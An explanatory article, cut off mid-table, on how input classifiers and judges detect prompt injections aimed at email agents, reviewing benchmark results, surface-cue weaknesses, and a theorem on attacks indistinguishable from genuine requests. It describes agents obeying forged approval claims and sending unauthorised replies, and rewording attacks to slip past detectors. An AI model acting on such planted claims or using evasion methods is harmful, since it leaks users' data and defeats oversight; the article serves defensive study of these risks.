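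An attacker can buy access to the same agent product a company uses and test messages in private, much as Radware did, until one works. Attackers usually get few tries at fooling a particular employee before she becomes suspicious. Employees also differ from one another, whereas a company's agents may all run on the same model. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least one by the end of eight months.

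Shared software also has an advantage because a developer can repair every copy at once. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak took effect without users having to learn anything. Changing people's behavior is much harder. Training at UC San Diego Health lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and Rozema and Davis found no significant effect.

The most basic difference between a human recipient and an agent is what each already knows. ShadowLeak's victim would know at once whether she had been at the meeting the email mentioned. An agent with access to her mailbox might find no record of the meeting, but it couldn't conclude from this that the meeting was invented, because many real meetings leave no record there either.

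## How input classifiers decide, and what tests of them found

Suppose the HR manager's company puts an input classifier in front of her agent, and a fake compliance request like the one in ShadowLeak arrives by email. The classifier usually receives only the text of the email, without the manager's request, her other mail or the staff directory, so it has even less information than the agent. It turns that text into a single number.

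### One email, from text to score

Prompt Guard 2, a free classifier from Meta, is a convenient example because Meta documents it in detail. With Prompt Guard 2 in place, the email goes through four steps:

1. Software splits the email into tokens. Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 at a time, which is a few hundred words, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to cut longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel.
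2. The model gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. In Meta's own example, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and a command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.
3. The software compares the scores with a cut-off that the operator has chosen, often 0.5.
4. If any segment scores above the cut-off, the software withholds the email. Otherwise the agent receives it.

Scoring a segment takes about a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip, so it is practical for a company to scan every message. But in this arrangement the filter doesn't pass the score to the agent, so an email that scored 0.49 arrives with no more warning than one that scored 0.001.

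The classifier's score reflects how much more closely the text resembles the attacks in the training data than the harmless examples. The more similar those examples are to the mail the company receives, the more accurate it is to read a score of 0.001 as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack.

### Small text models, judges and probes

The simplest filters are lists of suspicious phrases. Trained classifiers capture more complex patterns than these lists and cope better with new attacks, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Researchers have mostly tested three designs.

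Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI, a detector from the security company Protect AI, are small text models, each with well under a billion parameters. Both start from DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft language models that analyse text rather than write it. Developers then train the model further, or "fine-tune" it, on texts labelled as attacks (*z* = 1) or harmless (*z* = 0). According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, ProtectAI's training examples came from public datasets and from injections that the company wrote after studying research papers and security competitions.

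For each text the model produces a score *p*, and the training software computes a loss:

loss = −[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

An attack that scores 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total loss, while an attack that scores 0.01 adds 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total. The formula doesn't depend on why a text is an attack, so the model can reduce its loss by using any feature that separates the two labels.

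A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check whether a text contains an injection. It needs no special training, and the operator can describe in words what counts as an attack. It is slower and more expensive than a small text model, and it is vulnerable to prompt injection itself, like the detector in Willison's 2022 example.

A probe, like those of Ye and colleagues, classifies an email using a language model's internal activity. Software runs the email through the model, ignores the model's reply, and records the activity at one point in the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A simple classifier then computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A probe can draw on what the larger model has learned about language, but it needs access to the model's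 internals. To use a probe, a company that rents a closed model would have to run a second, open model alongside it.

### Surface cues

Most collections of known attacks consist largely of explicit commands to override earlier instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on them can learn the wording instead of the intent. The paper describes this danger as *I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent; *z*), where φ(*x*) is a surface feature of a text *x*, such as the presence of the word "override", and *z* is the text's label. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The inequality can't literally hold if the labels are correct, because an accurate label reveals the intent completely. The argument is better understood as a claim that models learn to rely on the wording because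 it is easier to detect than the intent.

Li and colleagues tested this on five off-the-shelf classifiers with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. They removed those words and ran the prompts again. ProtectAI flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them. For Prompt Guard 2, the share fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Since all the prompts were harmless, the words must have caused most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI's.

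Deepset, another free detector built on DeBERTa, flagged 87.6% of the prompts with the words and 86.7% without them, a difference of one prompt, so these words are not the main reason it flags prompts. Li and colleagues call the experiment causal evidence that surface wording drives refusals. The results support that claim for two of the five classifiers, but much less for Deepset. Because the experiment covers only harmless text, it shows that attack vocabulary can trigger a false alarm, but not that an attack without that vocabulary would get through.

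Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a simpler kind of classifier whose cues can be read directly, because it gives every word and two-word phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Apart from everyday words such as "and" and "you", the strongest signs of an attack included "tool", "internal", "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden". An HR manager's message asking staff to disregard last month's internal guidelines contains three of these words. Neural classifiers such as ProtectAI have no comparable list of word weights to inspect, so Shire and Kim offer the same explanation for them only as a hypothesis.

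### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they kept out of its training, and the results are often close to perfect. Max Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, thinks this method overstates how well classifiers work. For *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), he gathered 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections in emails, code, tables and tool outputs. The harmless texts include 10,000 emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse.

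Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, which left 17. Six of them contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises which dataset a text came from can label the texts in those 11 from that alone. A separate classifier, using the same internal activity as Fomin's main probe, identified the right dataset for 89.1% of texts.

The standard test, five-fold cross-validation, does not prevent this. It shuffles all the texts together and divides them into five parts, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. It then trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, rotating until each part has served as the test. Fomin compared this with a method he calls leave-one-dataset-out. He trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

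On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when it was tested on whole datasets left out of training. This means the share of pairs of one attack and one harmless input that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the drop could come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by between 1 and 25 percentage points on the six that Fomin could compare.

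AUROC fell by 8 percentage points on a Google model with 27 billion parameters and by about 16 on two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Results on the same dataset could differ greatly between models. On InjecAgent, which Han and colleagues also used, a probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both probes had scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation.

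Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the features that best identified each dataset. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 1.75. Deleting the 14 most suspicious features he had found barely changed the AUROC, evidently because the probe could use others, so he does not claim that dataset cues cause the whole gap.

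The Enron result is the most relevant to office mail. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. This is probably because the email datasets left in training, BIPIA and LLMail, consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe had little chance to learn that most emails are harmless.

A company could presumably lower that number by training a classifier on its own harmless mail, and Meta recommends fine-tuning on data from the application. But a classifier that has learned to treat the company's usual style as a sign of safety could give a low score to an attack written in that style.

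### How many attacks each classifier caught

Fomin also ran existing classifiers on the same collection, including LlamaGuard, a Meta model that screens conversations for harmful content, and a zero-shot judge, which was Llama 3.1 8B given a simple prompt with no examples. The table gives their recall on indirect attacks and their false-positive rates across all the harmless text.

| Classifier | Indirect attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
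|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Zero-shot judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Probe, cut-off 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, cut-off 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks of all kinds, but only because it flagged nearly everything. An office that used it would lose four out of five harmless messages. Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, flagged so little harmless text that a flag from it is strong evidence of an attack. But it also passed 63% of the indirect attacks, so a pass is only weak evidence that a message is safe.

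The comparison is a little unfair to some of the products, which were not built to catch these injections. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain requests for harmful content, the task Meta built it for. Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower purpose than its name suggests. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model labels a text as malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. The original Prompt Guard, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, had a separate label for indirect injections. Meta dropped that label in the second version because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". A contextually plausible injection contains no explicit override, so Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to catch it.

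Some of the misses may not be serious either. Nearly all the indirect attacks in the table come from BIPIA and LLMail. Many of BIPIA's "attacks" are harmless instructions inserted into a document, such as a request to recommend a book, and a filter should arguably let those through. Fomin doesn't mention removing them from the test data.

Meta reports a much better result for Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, where it prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for ProtectAI, while reducing the agent's usefulness by 3%. Meta doesn't describe how the attacks were worded. If they contained the explicit commands that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect, the result is consistent with Fomin's.

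The probe did best overall in a test that Fomin designed himself, but he put it at a disadvantage by leaving the test dataset out of its training data. A slightly higher false-positive rate can't explain the size of its advantage over most of the text classifiers on indirect attacks. It still missed a third of those attacks at the lower cut-off and nearly half at the higher one.

### What a judge's prompt changes

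The zero-shot judge's 7.1% doesn't say much about judges in general. Fomin gave the same Llama model four different prompts and ran each on a smaller sample of 10,054 texts, with these results:

| Prompt | Indirect attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
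| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the security-analyst prompt, the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, which makes the prompt impractical for email despite its otherwise promising results. Of the four prompts, the one with three examples is the best that a company could use. The probe caught 68.2% of the same attacks, with about as many false alarms as that prompt.

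An eight-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by current standards. Stronger models may well do better and may also depend less on the exact prompt. But the experiment shows that a single recall figure for "a language model as judge" means little without the prompt and the false-positive rate.

### Harmless prompts about security

Shire and Kim focused on false alarms in *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), which tests seven detectors. They trained three of these themselves: the word-weighing model and two fine-tuned neural models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were the ready-made injection detectors ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, Prompt Guard 2, and a small version of LlamaGuard.

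Their main measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the toy inbox from earlier, the classifier flagged eight attacks and nine harmless emails. Its precision is 8 of 17, or 47%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 0.59 out of a possible 1.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa model reached an F1 of 0.988 on the standard test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim then tested it on 872 harmless prompts that touched on subjects such as security, system prompts or how models behave, which they had selected from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. The model flagged 31.4% of these, and 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written to be as confusing as possible.

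Shire and Kim tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the 872 prompts. Among cut-offs that met the F1 target, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-weighing model. They didn't run this search on the four ready-made detectors, so the result doesn't rule out a detector that meets both targets.

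The cut-off helped so little because of how the scores were distributed. In one training run, the DeBERTa model gave 63% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less, and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. A cut-off high enough to avoid flagging the prompts that scored 0.9 or more would also let many real attacks through.

Adding training data reduced false alarms only on test prompts that resembled the new data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts full of security language to the training set. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Fomin found the same pattern on a larger scale. Shire and Kim's model had learned the style of the new examples but not what made them harmless. Adding examples from the same kind of source as the public prompts might work better, but Shire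 and Kim didn't try it.

Most office mail isn't about system prompts, so these percentages don't predict how often a filter would flag an HR department's mail. They are more relevant to an IT or security team, whose ordinary mail often contains warnings, access rules and instructions to run commands.

### Attacks that score close to zero

A company might accept an imperfect filter if it gave borderline scores to the attacks it missed, because staff could then check those cases by hand. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested whether ProtectAI and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 score missed attacks this way.

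He set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a public dataset of direct injections, then kept that cut-off for every other test, as a company might if it tuned a filter once and left it alone. For indirect attacks he used BIPIA, leaving out its innocuous instructions. That left 60 attacks that insert a scam or misinformation into the model's answer and 150 that take over the model's task, for example by making it translate or encode the answer.

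ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the 150 takeover attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. ProtectAI also flagged 40% of the harmless documents, so it was more likely to flag a harmless document than one of these attacks. Its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

To measure how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack, Biswas averaged 1 − *p* over each detector's misses, where *p* is the attack score. The result was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to count. The low cut-offs guaranteed a high result. They were 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.028 for ProtectAI, and a missed attack by definition scores below the cut-off, so the average could not have been below 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks averaged scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well under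 the cut-offs in most cases. These attacks would still never reach staff at a company that planned to have them check everything scoring between, say, 0.3 and 0.7.

A standard check of the scores can hide the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, among texts that score 0.1, about one in ten is an attack. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 was tested on the scam and misinformation attacks, its overall calibration error was low, at 0.06. On the attacks alone it was 0.91, because the average attack scored about 0.09 when it should have scored 1. The overall error was low because harmless documents outnumbered attacks by 13 to one, and the detector scored most of those documents correctly. In general, *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* texts can add at most *m*/*N* to the overall error, so missed attacks affect it less when attacks are rarer.

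One of Biswas's experiments comes close to testing injections in office prose. He took instructions with no harmful wording and had detectors score them alone and inside an ordinary document. Only the second case is an indirect injection, so a good detector should score it higher. ProtectAI's average score instead fell from 0.52 for the instructions alone to 0.07 inside the document. Meaningless filler of the same length left the score high, so the drop came from the document's harmless content rather than its length. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both settings.

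Biswas ran all 210 attacks on an open model with seven billion parameters, and 41% of them worked. ProtectAI had missed 64% of the attacks that worked, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60%. Neither detector was noticeably better at catching these attacks than the ones that failed.

Biswas also tested a judge built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. At its fixed cut-off, the judge missed 80% of the takeover attacks, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, which means it ranked most attacks above most harmless documents. The cut-off was too high. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so an operator could lower it to catch more attacks. Moving the cut-off would not fix ProtectAI, which missed 99% of the takeover attacks when Biswas reset its cut-off to allow 1% false alarms on the harmless documents.

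When Biswas included a note addressed directly to the judge in each attack, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. But the same note made ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2 catch far more attacks, presumably because it contained the kind of commanding language they react to.

### The attacks in these tests

ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2 appear in all three test programmes, and both developers also publish their own results. The two classifiers' recall varies greatly with the attacks used. The cut-offs also differ between rows, so small differences in recall mean little.

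| Tester | Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Prompts from datasets not used in training (Protect AI); jailbreaks (Meta) | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Shire and Kim | Single prompts of six types | 85.8% | 36.9% |
| Fomin | Indirect injections | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Biswas | Task takeovers inside documents | 30.7% | 30.7% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would expect the classifier to miss at most one attack in 40. The other rows aren't a safe guide to the HR manager's inbox either, because few of their attacks resemble ShadowLeak. A BIPIA attack is typically an instruction added to the end of an unrelated document. One InjecAgent attack is a request, placed in the description of a laptop, to send the user's search history to a stranger. Neither attack includes an explanation of why the request belongs there, and that kind of explanation made ShadowLeak work.

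Two of the collections come closer. LLMail contains emails that contestants wrote in a public competition to make an email assistant take actions its user hadn't authorised. Fomin's probe caught 71.4% of them, but he doesn't separate the plausible ones from the blunt ones. About a quarter of the attacks in *PIDS-Bench* build a false context instead of giving an explicit override, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught 99.8% of a sample of these, the most encouraging result in any of the tests. However, the model had trained on attacks from the same sources, which Fomin showed inflates scores. Shire and Kim also sorted attacks into types using matching rules, not by how believable they were.

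Most of these tests also didn't let attackers adapt to the detector. Fomin used fixed collections of attacks, as did Shire and Kim, and neither study let an attacker see a score and try again. Biswas included one simple adaptive attacker, a program that reworded 91 attacks and kept the versions that scored lowest. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI's from 65% to 87%. Rewording also made the attacks less effective, so only about one in six both got past the detector and still worked on the target model. Biswas regards that as a minimum because the program had only four attempts at each attack, and real attackers can make more.

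None of the three programmes separately measured recall on injections written as believable office requests. Measuring it would require a set of malicious emails written to pass as routine business, and legitimate ones for comparison.

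## Why the email alone cannot settle the question

To test classifiers on believable office requests, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails. A language model wrote both emails in each pair, keeping the business details the same and changing a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement ready for sign-off. The first version adds that company rules already authorise the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The second says only that an automated reply from the assistant would be fine.

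The first version counts as the attack because the recipient never gave that authorisation. Each attack email makes one of the eight kinds of false claim about permission. The two emails in a pair have the same tone and nearly the same length. Both mention the recipient's assistant or an automated reply, so a classifier can't succeed just by spotting the word "assistant".

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two Meta classifiers, the original Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They gave the classifiers only the emails, not what the user had asked for. The original had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where random guessing gives 0.5.

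Neither figure is much use to a company, but chance alone doesn't explain them. With 4,200 emails of each kind, chance would rarely move the AUROC by more than about 0.01. Both classifiers were reacting weakly to something in the changed clause, but in opposite directions.

The original model may have scored low because it has a separate label for indirect injections. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* illustrates that label with a polite request to recommend one product over all others. Many of the neutral clauses are polite invitations to have the assistant reply, which resemble that example more than a statement about company policy does. In Biswas's tests, the scores of the larger Prompt Guard 2 depended mainly on how harmful an instruction sounded. Harmful instructions averaged 0.07 to 0.11, and innocuous ones averaged 0.005 or less. A request to confirm receipt of a contract sounds harmless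 in both versions.

### How fair the test was

Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit overrides, and the test set contains none, so its score doesn't measure how well it detects them. But Meta's developer documentation also describes the model as detecting prompt injections, which it defines as untrusted text that causes a model to execute unintended instructions. A company that read this definition could reasonably expect some protection against the contracts email. The low score therefore still matters to buyers, but the objection limits the result to two classifiers from one company.

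Other detectors may do better. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests a small model trained to find injections in web pages. The model's F1 was 0.98 on the pages' original code and about 0.93 on two simplified text versions, with false-positive rates between 1.4% and 7.4%. Wording still mattered. Converting the pages to Markdown, one of the simplified formats, lowered recall by 14 to 16 percentage points for three less direct kinds of attack, but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions.

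Evidence from email is less encouraging. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examines a sample of a detector's errors in predicting which attacks would fully succeed. Missed attacks made up 44% of the sample, and many were meeting confirmations that looked like normal scheduling. This detector was meant for email agents, so the complaint about Prompt Guard 2's purpose doesn't apply to it.

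A classifier trained on the paired emails would probably score far above 0.59. In three of the published examples, the attacker writes that the assistant is "pre-authorized", "pre-cleared" or "pre-approved", and even a list of suspicious phrases would catch those. But the test set contains no emails in which such a claim is true. A classifier could get a perfect score by flagging every mention of prior approval, but in a real office it would also block a travel refund that the head of department had approved.

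*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) leaves the same gap in a different setting, where users ask a chatbot for harmful help in innocent wording. The researchers designed a filter specifically for this attack, and it blocked many of the attempts even though it saw only the request. They did not measure how many innocent requests it would also block. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the filter detected bad intentions or blocked a whole category of questions.

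Both emails mention an assistant, so the test also removes a clue that a filter could use in an inbox today and might have used against ShadowLeak. But EchoLeak didn't contain that clue, and the clue will become less useful as people get used to writing to colleagues who have agents.

The attacker in these emails also asks for very little, only a confirmation. An attacker who wants personnel records has to mention the records and tell the agent where to send them. Those details give a classifier more to detect, so the near-chance scores may not apply to emails that attempt data theft.

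A further objection concerns the user's instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired every email with two of them, one asking only for a summary and the other asking the agent to reply. For the contracts emails, the right action in each case is:

| What the user asked for | Neutral email | Email with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise what is pending | Send nothing | Send nothing |
| Reply to confirm receipt | Send a confirmation | Send a confirmation |

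The right action depends on what the user asked for, so it differs between the rows but is the same in both columns. If she wants only a summary, the agent shouldn't reply to either email. If she wants replies, it should answer both, because she has authorised the confirmation herself and the false claim of approval doesn't change that. The classifiers had to tell the columns apart, so even one with an AUROC of 1 could have identified only which emails claimed approval, not whether the agent should reply.

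This is a serious criticism of the AUROC figures. A neutral email isn't a fully harmless example if it can draw an unauthorised reply, and an agent built on Llama 3.3 and instructed only to summarise replied to about half of the emails of each kind. But the objection also supports the paper's broader argument, because whether a reply is right depends on the user's instruction, which the classifiers never saw.

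### The comparison with lie detection

OpenAI wrote that spotting these attacks is as hard as spotting a lie, but it cited no research on lying. Most of the extensive research on the subject supports the comparison. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, summarises a review of 206 experiments in which 24,483 people judged statements as they heard them, without training or help. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. As a lie filter, they would have a recall of 47% and a false-positive rate of 39%.

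Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, attributes the poor results mostly to the liars' behavior rather than the judges' skill. The signs of lying vary between people and situations, so there is often no reliable signal. He also warns against quoting the 54% as a general measure of human ability, because it comes from experiments in which people could judge only by the speaker's behavior. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie afterwards, from other evidence.

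An input classifier works under conditions much like those in laboratory studies of deception detection. It must decide immediately from the message alone, without checking with anyone. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* notes that people detect deception better when they know the situation or have information about its context. OpenAI thinks filters often lack this information.

Software is better than people at finding lies in text, but progress seems to have stalled. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 classification models and estimated their accuracy at 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models did no better than older statistical methods. The paper suggests a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because several unrelated methods that rely on human coders reach the same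 range.

That figure applies when lies and truths are equally common. When nine statements in ten were of one kind, the models' average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. In most offices, honest mail outnumbers attacks by far more than nine to one.

The ceiling describes past research and isn't a fixed limit. Only 12 of the reports in the analysis used large language models, and stronger recent ones may do better. According to *Looking Into The Past* (2026), researchers have also often classified statements one at a time, even when the surrounding material would have supplied necessary context.

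A false claim of approval also differs from the lies in most of these studies. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed concern fake reviews, whose writers have to invent an experience, which can leave traces in their style. An attacker who writes that the head of department has approved a refund has little to invent and can copy the sentence word for word from an honest email. But unlike the writer of a fake review, who only wants people to believe it, the attacker needs the agent to do something, and someone can check that action against the facts.

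### Two situations that look the same

If the attacker copies the honest email exactly, reading it more carefully won't help the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this in a theorem about an agent deciding whether to take an action *a*, such as sending a confirmation.

Let *o* be everything the agent can observe when it decides. This includes the user's instruction, the email, the agent's memory and the result of any checks it has run. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(*o*, *a*) that it takes the action after observing *o*. Now consider two possible situations:

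- In *w*⁺, the action is appropriate. The head of department really did approve the refund.
- In *w*⁻, the action is inappropriate. An attacker has written the same claim, and nothing that the agent has verified contradicts it.

The theorem assumes that both situations produce the same observation, so *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻) = *o*. It then follows that

π(*O*(*w*⁻), *a*) + [1 − π(*O*(*w*⁺), *a*)] = 1

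The first term is the probability that the agent obeys the attacker. The second is the probability that it refuses the genuine request. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent observes *o* in both situations, so it takes the action with the same probability in both. Call that probability *p*.
2. In *w*⁻ acting is the mistake, and the agent makes it with probability *p*. In *w*⁺ refusing is the mistake, and the agent makes it with probability 1 − *p*.
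3. The two probabilities add up to *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be a half or more. An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way will either obey the attacker every time or refuse the genuine request every time. Making the agent more cautious lowers *p*, so it obeys the attacker less often but refuses the genuine request more often by the same amount. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decision.

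Real attacks rarely match genuine requests exactly, and any difference helps the agent tell them apart in proportion to its size. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of attacks and 10% of genuine requests, and the two are otherwise alike. An agent that refuses whenever it sees the phrase will obey 70% of the attacks and refuse 10% of the genuine requests. These error rates add up to 80%, compared with 100% if attacks and genuine requests were identical. No policy can get the total lower in this case.

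### When the theorem applies

The algebra is trivial, so the theorem's importance depends on how often two such situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not prove such situations exist in every deployment. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm determines whether the action is appropriate.

It is easy to find cases where an input classifier that reads only the email would have to treat the same text differently. Suppose the contracts email with the false claim arrives when the user has asked for a summary, and the agent would act on the claim. The filter should stop the email. If the same email arrives when the user has asked for confirmations, the filter should let it through. Because the filter receives identical text in both cases, the theorem applies to its decision, and more training on emails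 cannot change that.

The agent can tell those two days apart because it knows what the user asked for. It still has trouble with open-ended instructions such as the HR manager's. If she approved a records check in a corridor conversation, the agent might not be able to tell a genuine request that mentions her approval from a forged one, even after searching her mail and the staff directory.

Verification can remove the ambiguity. The agent could ask the manager, who knows whether the conversation took place. A cryptographic signature could show who sent the email, and a company record could show whether the employee's file is incomplete. If a trusted check gives different results in the two situations, the agent's observations are no longer identical, so the theorem no longer applies.

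A check helps only if it separates the two situations. For example, a valid signature proves that the message came from a compliance officer's account, but not that she is allowed to have the records or that nobody has stolen her password. Under the theorem, a check also doesn't count if the agent could run it in principle but lacks the time or budget.

*ClawSafety* (2026) offers some evidence that agents already benefit from checking. Its researchers placed malicious emails from supposedly trusted senders among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. Attempts that relied on a single false email failed, even when the false details were realistic. The agent defended itself mainly by comparing any change a sender claimed with every other source it had. This works as long as the attacker doesn't control those sources too.

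Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim in their abstract that an attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked action appears legitimate, which is more than they prove. They argue informally that attackers can keep inventing new stories, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an agent with broad powers and little supervision, and they expect ambiguity about what is legitimate to become more common as agents become more autonomous. It is less persuasive for a narrow action. If a company requires a call to a number already on file before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, inventing more stories does not help the attacker.

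The problem so far has been missing information. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues for a different limit, on computing power. It shows that, for some language models, an attacker can hide harmful instructions in a prompt that no filter much faster than the model can tell from a harmless one. This result assumes that some puzzles cannot be solved without a long computation. A slower filter could solve the puzzle and find the instructions, but no amount of computing can determine from the email alone whether the manager gave her approval in the corridor.

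### What each mistake costs

When an agent can't tell a genuine request from a malicious one, it can still consider which mistake would be worse. Let *b* be the harm from refusing a genuine request, in delay and annoyance, and let *L* be the harm from obeying a malicious one. Let *s* be the malicious share of requests that look the same to the agent.

If the agent always acts, it loses *L* on the malicious requests, for an average cost of *sL* per request. If it always refuses, it loses *b* on the genuine ones, for an average of (1 − *s*)*b*. Acting is cheaper as long as *sL* < (1 − *s*)*b*, which rearranges to

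*s* < *b* / (*b* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongly refused request costs the company $10, and one in 200 of these requests is malicious. The table compares an agent that can lose $10,000 on a malicious request with one that can lose at most $100.

| Loss from one bad request | Acting pays if the malicious share is below | Average cost of acting | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.1% | $50.00 | $9.95 |
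| $100 | 9.1% | $0.50 | $9.95 |

If obeying a malicious request could lose the company $10,000, the agent should refuse all of these requests, even though 199 out of 200 are genuine. It should accept them all if the loss is capped at $100. The agent is no better at recognising attacks in the second case and will obey every malicious request, but the company gains more from the genuine requests than it loses to the malicious ones.

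Better detection could also make acting on the request worthwhile. With $10,000 at risk, a filter would have to remove just over 80% of the malicious requests without stopping any genuine ones, which is hard when the two look alike.

The agent's third option is to ask the user. If a question takes up $2 of her time and she always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever acting and refusing would each cost more than $2 on average. With $10,000 at risk, that means asking whenever the malicious share is between 0.02% and 80%. With the loss capped at $100, the agent can act without asking until the share reaches 2%, so a cap reduces interruptions as well as losses. The calculation ignores that she may stop reading the questions and approve everything.

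The rule simplifies in other ways too. The company has to estimate *s*, and attackers can change it. If they learn that an agent accepts every refund request under $100, they will send more, and the malicious share could climb past 9.1%. They could also repeat a successful request. A hundred payments of $100 add up to the original $10,000, so the company has to cap the total as well as each payment.

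Some losses are also difficult to cap in dollars. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose software limits how much she can refund. That limit works because a refund has an amount. It wouldn't work for a home address, because the company can't recover any of it once the agent has sent it to a stranger. The limit has to restrict which data the agent can reach or where it can send that data.

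## What a filter is worth in daily use

The made-up inbox used earlier to define recall held ten attacks in 100 emails, and few offices would receive that many. When attacks are rarer, a filter still catches the same share of them, but a much larger share of its alarms are false because there are more harmless emails for every attack.

### Ten attacks among 100,000 emails

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, ten of them attacks. It could install Prompt Guard 2, which in Fomin's tests had a recall of 37.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or Fomin's own probe at its higher cut-off, with 53.1% and 3.7%. An average day would look like this:

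| | Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Attacks missed | 6.3 | 4.7 |
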